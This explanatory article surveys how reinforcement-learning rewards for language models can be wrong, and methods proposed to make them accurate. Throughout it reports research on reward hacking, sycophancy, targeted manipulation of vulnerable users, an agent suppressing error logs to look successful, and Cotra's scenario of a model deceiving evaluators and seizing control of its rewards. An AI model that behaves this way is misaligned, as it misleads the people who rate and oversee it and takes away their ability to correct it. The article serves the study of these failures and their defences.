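# Accurate reinforcement: training rewards that track true outcomes

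## What makes a reward accurate

Accurate reinforcement aims to train an AI system with rewards that match the real quality of its work. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, an evaluator gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make attempts with a high reward more common. The evaluator may be a person, a program with an answer key, another AI model or some mixture. Any of them can mistake a bad answer for a good one, and training then strengthens the bad answer. If this happens often enough, the system may learn to give answers that look right to the evaluator, whether or not they are. In 2022, the writer Holden Karnofsky used the name "accurate reinforcement" for ways of preventing this.

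The problem is most pressing for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then learn to imitate sample answers, and then usually go through reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the large-scale use of this last stage to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. InstructGPT's reward came from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human preferences. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many developers now prefer to use an automatic check, called a verifier, wherever the task allows one, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose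 RLVR because every training prompt had a clear programmatic check, so they could avoid the noise of a learned reward model.

### From a reward to a changed model

Given a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. The computer draws one of them, and the process repeats until the response ends, so ten runs can give ten different solutions. A model viewed as a source of responses with certain probabilities is called a policy. Yang and colleagues call the prompt and the text so far the state, and the next token the action. The reward is typically zero at every step until the end, when the whole response receives a single number.

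In each step of training, the policy produces several responses to the same prompt, and the evaluator gives each a reward, often just 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The training program compares these rewards and changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the better-rewarded responses become more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then answers the next prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 responses to each question. That makes about 5.3 million responses that each needed a reward, far too many for experts to read carefully.

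The comparison inside the loop often follows group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If n responses to one prompt have the rewards r₁ to rₙ, then response i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

or, in words, its own reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how far the rewards spread). As *COPO* (2025) describes the update, responses above the group's average become more likely and responses below it less likely. Suppose a group has four responses and only one earns a 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a strong push.

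If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any reward that gives most of a group the same score.

The main alternative to GRPO is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, that is trained to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the group's average reward instead. Both methods limit how far a single update can move the policy, and both commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. These limits make training steadier, but they don't depend on whether an answer was right.

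The reward also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single response. In the simplest form of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. If a solution contains a mistake but recovers by luck and ends on the correct number, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. The alternative is to score each reasoning step separately, which requires an evaluator that can judge steps.

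The formula uses whatever numbers the evaluator supplies, whether or not they are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### The intended reward and its substitutes

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The true reward is the one the designer intends, for instance 1 if a program really works and 0 if it does not. The evaluator's verdict is what a particular person or checker concludes about the program. The proxy is a substitute for that verdict, used in training when the evaluator is too slow or expensive to consult millions of times. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines all three for human feedback. Its true reward typically comes from experts with no time limit, often several working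 together, and is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. The verdict comes from individual people under time pressure, who take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The proxy is usually a reward model trained on such people's preferences, so it inherits their weaknesses.

One of their tasks, writing programs for algorithmic problems, shows how much the three can differ. Each problem came with unit tests, which compare a program's output on a given input with the expected output. The true reward was 1 if the program passed every test, 34 of them on average. A human evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Such evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues used a training proxy that checked whether the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. A program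 that handles small inputs but fails on large ones has a true reward of 0, yet it would earn a 1 from the proxy and quite possibly from the person as well.

Error can thus enter through the raters' judgments or through the reward model's predictions of them, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. A reward model that copied its human raters perfectly would also copy their systematic mistakes. Even if the raters made no mistakes, the model would still have to extrapolate to responses unlike any they rated. A verifier usually removes the second source of error because its verdict is the training reward, but that verdict can still be wrong.

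Designers have to decide what the true reward is, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The same check can therefore be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. In mathematics, designers usually want to reward a correct final answer. If they want to reward valid reasoning instead, a correct answer reached through faulty steps should earn nothing, and a verifier that checks only the final number will wrongly reward it.

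### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward, such as the program that passes two easy tests. A false negative is a correct response that does not earn it, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2" and the checker compares text character by character. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the evaluator accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

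Suppose a policy writes 100 answers and 40 of them are correct. The evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The evaluator rewards 66 answers, of which 30 (45%) are wrong. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages GRPO assigns when rewards are 0 or 1. If a share p of the responses earns the reward, each rewarded response gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each unrewarded one gets −√(p/(1−p)). With p at 0.66, these are about +0.72 and −1.39. GRPO therefore reinforces the 30 rewarded wrong answers as strongly as the 36 rewarded correct ones, and it penalizes the 4 correct answers that the evaluator rejected almost twice as strongly. With a perfect evaluator, the 40 correct answers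 would each have received about +1.22 and the 60 wrong ones about −0.82.

The share of rewards that goes to wrong answers depends on how good the policy already is, as well as on the evaluator's false positive rate. If only 10 of the 100 answers are correct, the same evaluator rewards 9 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so 83% of the answers it rewards are wrong. If 80 are correct, that share drops to 12%. On hard problems, where few answers are correct, even a modest false positive rate can lead the evaluator to reward more wrong answers than correct ones.

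Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The evaluator in the table judges 66 of the 100 answers correctly. An evaluator that accepted 6 of the 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones would also be right on 66, but every answer it rewarded would be correct. An evaluator that rejected everything would be right on 60, but the policy would learn nothing because every reward would be equal. The effect of such errors over thousands of updates depends heavily on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce.

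### What a reward can rest on

Designers have tried basing rewards on different kinds of evidence, which vary in how long the signal takes to arrive and where errors can enter.

| The reward rests on | When the signal arrives | Who or what could be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A person's opinion | After the person has read the response; at once if a reward model stands in | The reader, and the reward model that imitates readers |
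| An assisted or stepwise judgement | After the judge has used the help, or has scored each step | The judge, or the source of the help |
| A reference answer or test | As soon as the check has run | The checker, through a wrong key, a clumsy comparison or missing tests |
| A later event | When the event has happened and someone has published the result | Whoever or whatever records the outcome |
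| A rubric applied by a model | As soon as the judge model has marked the criteria | The judge model; the rubric may also omit what matters |
| The model's own agreement | Once there are enough responses for a vote | The model itself, when its mistakes agree |
| The model's internal state | As soon as a small classifier has read it | The classifier, and the grader whose labels it learned |

A reward's accuracy depends heavily on whether the policy's own words can influence the grading. The clearest case where they can't is when the reward depends on a later event. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate the probability of a future event and reward it according to what then happens. A separate language model looks up the outcome in later news without seeing the forecast, so it can make mistakes, but the forecast can't cause them. Waiting for the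 outcome delays training. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store each day's predictions at 20:00, look for the outcomes at 20:30 the next day, and only then compute the rewards and update the policy. Turtel and colleagues avoid the wait by using events that are already over but happened after the forecasting model's training data ends, and by hiding all later news from that model.

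A check against a reference answer is almost as hard to sway, and it gives a result immediately. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy has to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the answer key. For code, a compiler runs the response against test cases. Persuasive prose around the answer doesn't affect these checks, but they can still give the wrong result if the key is wrong, the program compares the answers incorrectly, or the tests miss cases.

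Most requests have no answer key. For these, a rubric lists the criteria for a good response, and a judge model decides which ones a given response meets. In one version of the method, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set the reward to the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, a response that misses only the important one earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They note that checking against an answer key is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. With a rubric, however, a judge model reads the response and may be misled by it.

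A reward based on a model's agreement with itself needs no answer key or judge. The method in *TTRL* (2025) samples many answers to a question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards the responses that match it. If 30 of 64 samples agree on a wrong number, 20 give the right one and the rest vary, the 30 wrong answers earn a 1 and the 20 correct ones earn a 0. After the update, the wrong number is likely to win the next vote by more. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe this as mistaking popularity for correctness and trace it to a closed loop in which the model produces the candidates, votes on them and learns from its own vote.

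Rewards can be based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, because these can carry information that its written answers do not express. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers called probes to predict from those activations what an expensive grader with web search would decide about a factual claim. During training, the probes read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processes text written by the policy, the model being trained. The policy therefore cannot evade detection by changing the activations the probes read, though it still chooses the words that produce them. A probe can be more accurate than the grader it learned from only by luck.

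A single training run can use several of these sources. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, reward models for general requests, and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward's accuracy therefore varied from prompt to prompt.

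## Human ratings as the reward, from 2017

Reinforcement learning's early successes were on tasks where a program could compute the reward, such as video games with a score. Nobody knows how to write such a program for scrambling an egg, but most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a reward from such choices, and the RLHF behind later chatbots uses the same approach.

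A contractor watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and then picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. This took three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict the choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, its predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

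With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that the person will pick the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a rater can make a mistake even when one clip is clearly better.

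The policy trained on the predicted rewards while the contractors kept comparing new clips. To test the method, the researchers chose tasks that had a true reward and hid it from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but on Qbert the policy never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. The method could also teach behavior that had no ready-made reward. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

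In one test, the researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, when the policy still performed poorly, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep rating as the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters watched through a single camera, and the policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More comparisons would not have helped, because the raters themselves were misjudging what they saw. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

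### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The same mistake can easily happen with software agents, because much of their work is out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to install graphics drivers and CUDA, a programming toolkit. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. A failed CUDA installation then leaves no trace in the log, so it looks the same as one the agent never attempted.

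Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. When the log shows no error, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values the outcome at −1. If the agent did hide a failure, that estimate is 4 too high. The user would have rated a visible error message −5, so the comparisons train the reward model to score hiding errors above showing them.

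Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, and underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the estimate errs in the other direction or is exact. Ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, trains the policy to maximize the evaluator's estimate. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises the average overestimation error and so looks better. In overjustification, it lowers the average underestimation error while serving the user less well. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

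Overjustification is the less obvious of the two faults. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. A suspicious evaluator takes the empty log to mean that the agent skipped the installation. The agent can get a higher reward by turning on detailed logging, which produces pages of output the user doesn't want. Telling evaluators to be more skeptical can therefore replace one fault with another.

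One could instead build the evaluator's beliefs into the reward learning. This method found the truly best policy in three of four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, who attribute one of the three successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF never found it. But the method needs an exact model of what evaluators believe, which nobody has for real people. Even an exact model may not be enough to recover the true reward. For example, a successful installation of CUDA looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user would mind the suppression.

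### Pushing too hard on a reward model

These results assume a reward model that captures the evaluators' choices perfectly, but real reward models make errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of those errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the humans. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores under both models. Both scores rose at first, but past some point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect known as overoptimization.

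Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and another for reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses and used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy,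 which many developers rely on, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, as Christiano's team recommended, slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain, according to findings by Wolf and colleagues cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

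Gao's team had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this for a simplified world in which the qualities of responses are independent draws from a bell curve, and test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

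In all the experiments with a gold model, its scores are correct by definition. The experiments measure how badly a reward model reproduces those scores, and can't show what happens when the ratings come from a hurried person.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues studied that question with human evaluators, in about 150 hours of evaluation. They used the programming task and a set of two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy had to choose an answer and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

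The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two different reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. For programs, the reward was the pair of easy tests. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

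Each policy then answered 250 questions or problems, before and after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators' verdicts changed a good deal more:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
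| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training. The false positive rates come from items that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it missed. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evaluators who judged programs even spent slightly longer on the ones written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

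The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant, but after training they were consistent and supported by invented quotations or statistics. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of those tests, but the evaluator could see its mistake.

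In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training on the true reward instead and having people judge 160 of the items. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate grew much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A developer who judged these runs by human approval alone would have preferred the less accurate reward.

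### The reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the experiment in detail in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They had meant to build on the work, and while rerunning its code they noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the three asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones. The policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't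 check its answer, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The starting figure depends somewhat on how one counts, since their training curve begins at 36%, but accuracy rose either way.

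They also ran the new setup with the shortened stories put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the original setup. The change of model or of prompt had evidently removed some of the reward hacking already, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. They did not test which of the two changes made the difference.

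Wen's team told the critics that the limits were deliberate, because real judges often can't read everything either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answer that the paper never mentions this choice, and that the judges in the earlier study it follows had other help checking an argument.

Much of the original study still stands, because the replication was small. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the critics didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the training on programs. The human measurements are therefore unaffected. The evaluators had the full passage, and they approved far more wrong answers after training than before. The reply does undermine the claim that standard RLHF caused this, at least for the reading questions, where a careful developer would have given the reward model the text. The task-specific reward model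 didn't have the text either, so its result is also doubtful.

The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the reward did involve running every program, and it missed the same kinds of errors that the human evaluators tended to miss. The result is still a fair example of how training on a weak check can produce work that passes similar weak checks.

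Neither side disputes that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that this happens by comparing models before and after RLHF. The share of responses that the evaluator rated perfect rose to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) also became more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace.

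### Ratings from users: GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a released product involved a different kind of rater. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

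The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

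OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly tested the model against the same signal that had helped train it.

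A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this effect for the standard form of RLHF in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In this form, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. If every agreeing response scores one point higher, the model will agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A model that almost never agreed initially would change much less. In their experiments, reward models favored agreement on many prompts, and this bias shifted the language models' behavior in every setup they tried.

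Paid annotators can have this bias too, but a developer has more control over them. Wen's team tried out 45 people for the reading task, dropped those who were too inaccurate or simply agreed with the model, and paid the rest twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. ChatGPT's users aren't held accountable for their ratings, and they are often judging advice about their own lives and opinions. Chatbot Arena is in between, since its visitors write their own prompts but compare two replies side by side.

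A policy can also learn to exploit differences between users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of those conversations would see almost nothing wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would at least count opinions that people form after seeing how the advice turned out.

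## 2022: the term "accurate reinforcement" and the approaches it covered

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training on human judgment would routinely reward deception. Cotra then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was her manager. She imagined a company called Magma that trains a single model to do scientific research on a computer. The model learns to predict text and images, then to imitate people, and then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards from human judgment and automatic scores. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to get there, and that the company takes only obvious precautions. She offers these assumptions as a starting point for analysis, not as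 a forecast.

A model that can do machine learning research will understand how it is trained, including the habits and blind spots of the people who rate it. Those people make systematic mistakes, and when the model knows they are wrong, it gets more reward for agreeing with them than for telling the truth. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that works out that the Earth orbits the Sun. In a subtler case, a model makes a supply chain more efficient from day to day, and evaluators notice the improvement but not that the supply chain has become more fragile in a rare crisis.

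A policy that is "playing the training game," in Cotra's phrase, behaves as well as an always-honest policy wherever its evaluators can tell the difference, and misleads them wherever that earns more reward. The two policies earn the same reward on most tasks, and the deceptive one earns more on the rest. The honest policy can therefore match it only if training contains no case in which the model could see that deception would earn more reward.

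Ordinary precautions change how the model can gain by misbehaving, but they don't remove the incentive. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, the model gains by exploiting the mistakes that thoughtful people make, and if Magma sets traps, it gains by recognizing them. Large penalties for misdeeds that Magma discovers would make such misdeeds rarer, but would also favor a model that waits until nobody can catch it. Cotra expects the danger to come after release, when many copies of the model do research faster than people can follow. Seizing control of the rewards might then earn more reward than pleasing the evaluators, and control would also be useful to a model that had learned some other goal.

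Cotra's argument depends heavily on how reliably training finds the highest-scoring policy. Some researchers told her that honesty might be a simpler or more natural pattern, which training would find first and then keep even if it earned slightly less reward. She replies that it would be risky to count on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model, yet too weak to replace honesty with a higher-scoring policy. The experiments with human evaluators support only the early part of her argument. They show that a flawed reward can raise approval without raising correctness, but the models in them didn't need to understand their own training, and the results provide little evidence about a takeover.

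### Karnofsky's answer

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 29, Karnofsky (2022) asked what Magma could do about this if it had six months to two years to prepare. One of his answers was accurate reinforcement. He defines its goal as training difficult and valuable behavior while ensuring that the reinforcement is correct, meaning neither mistaken nor manipulated by the AI being trained. He calls the evaluator the "supervisor".

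In Karnofsky's example, an AI writes a program from a person's description, and the supervisor checks that the program is readable, works as intended and does nothing else. Suppose the program also corrupts the tools used to build and test it (the development environment), so that it seems to perform better than it does. If the supervisor misses this, the AI earns a higher reward, and training strengthens the habit of looking for exploits that supervisors won't notice. Karnofsky lists five approaches that might prevent this mistake. He applies only the first to the program in any detail, but the others could apply to it too.

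Magma could split the program into small pieces and have the supervisor judge each one separately. A reviewer might miss three lines in two thousand that alter the test records, but would probably question them if shown only those lines and told that they are supposed to sort a list. Karnofsky adds that an AI trained to imitate these judgments could save time, though this brings back the errors of a reward model. Tampering spread over several innocent-looking pieces might also get through. Critics of his post doubted that difficult work can be divided this way. They argued that a million chess players rated 1500 could not combine to beat one rated 2800, because so much of a strong player's judgment is intuition.

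In a debate, one AI would argue that the program does what it should and another that it doesn't, with a person or a third AI deciding between them. The opponent has a reason to find the tampering. Karnofsky notes that it needn't be more capable than a human expert in general, as long as it can see the same openings for deception as the AI that wrote the program. It can point to the exact line, and the supervisor could then confirm the charge by running the program in a clean environment. Many disputes have no such test, and a supervisor may not know which AI is lying. Karnofsky also worries that the opponent might keep quiet in the hope that more powerful AI systems would later reward it. He suggests using AIs with different abilities and incentives, which would find it harder to coordinate. The critics were more pessimistic. They argued that the theoretical case for debate assumes judges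 who reason perfectly, and that a dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to locate.

A third approach is to give supervisors as much of the AI's knowledge as possible. The AI might teach them, or researchers might extract the knowledge from its internal workings. A reviewer who understood the development environment as well as the AI did would recognize the tampering on sight.

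Karnofsky calls a closely related property legibility. Suppose Magma asks an AI to prototype a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. The AI could produce software that nobody understands and step-by-step instructions for factory workers, and when asked why the plan should work, reply that it has been right about such things before. People follow the instructions, get a good panel and reward the AI. Alternatively, the AI could explain the engineering so thoroughly that a team of readers could build the panel and explain it themselves. Both answers lead to the same panel, so a reward based only on the panel cannot favor the second, even though only the second lets the supervisor notice if the plan also does something else.

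The supervisor could also use the AI's internal state. Karnofsky suggests asking the AI what will happen when the program runs. If researchers could read the AI's expectations from its activations, a false answer would not match them, and the supervisor could reward honesty directly. But this could train the AI to make its internal state look honest. Karnofsky therefore sees a strong case for reserving such readings for tests, since an AI that has never been penalized for its internal state has had less pressure to disguise it. Prasad's team later tried to avoid this problem during training by using a frozen model for its probes.

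Finally, Magma could put a lot of time and effort into each verdict. A team that rebuilt the environment from scratch and compared the results would very likely find the corruption. Karnofsky says this is most practical when an AI can learn from very few rewards. Developers now train models on far more, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million. Magma could get by with fewer careful verdicts by training a reward model on them, but *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* warns that the policy could then exploit the reward model's errors, even if every verdict was perfect.

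### Audits at 100 times the effort

Karnofsky proposes applying intensive checks to only some of the work. Magma would pick some code that had passed its normal checks as safe and functional, and put perhaps 100 times the usual effort into examining it, using its best people and AI examiners running on huge amounts of computing power. It could also re-examine work from early in training with AI assistance that didn't exist at the time.

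The cost is manageable if audits are rare. Auditing one program in a hundred at 100 times the normal cost would roughly double the total cost of evaluation. If 1% of approved programs contained tampering and an audit always found it, 300 random audits would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one case. These figures are illustrations, not Karnofsky's. This all depends on the quality of the audits, because no number of them will expose tampering that even the best examiners can't recognize.

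Karnofsky thinks Magma should respond to a bad audit by concluding that its methods are failing, looking for better ones and warning other developers, rather than by penalizing the AI and carrying on. This fits Cotra's point about patience, since penalizing the AI for the cases the audit found might only teach it to hide the next ones better.

### Larger penalties for what is harder to catch

Karnofsky also suggests "skewed reinforcement" as a remedy for verdicts that remain imperfect. The supervisor would give especially large penalties for the kinds of misbehavior that are hardest to detect, much as a city that checks few parking meters can compensate with heavy fines.

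He gives no numbers, and the calculations below are neither his nor his critics'. Suppose an exploit earns 1 if nobody notices it and costs a penalty L if the supervisor catches it, which happens with probability d. An honest failure or a blank answer earns 0. The exploit's average reward is

(1 − d) − dL

which is below zero only if L is greater than (1 − d)/d. At d = 5%, the penalty has to exceed 19.

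False alarms lower the average reward for honest, correct work, and larger penalties lower it further. The last two columns of this table show that average when the supervisor mistakes 1% or 5% of the work for an exploit and applies the penalty in the second column.

| Chance of catching the exploit | Penalty must exceed | Honest success, 1% false alarms | Honest success, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
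| 50% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough | – | – |

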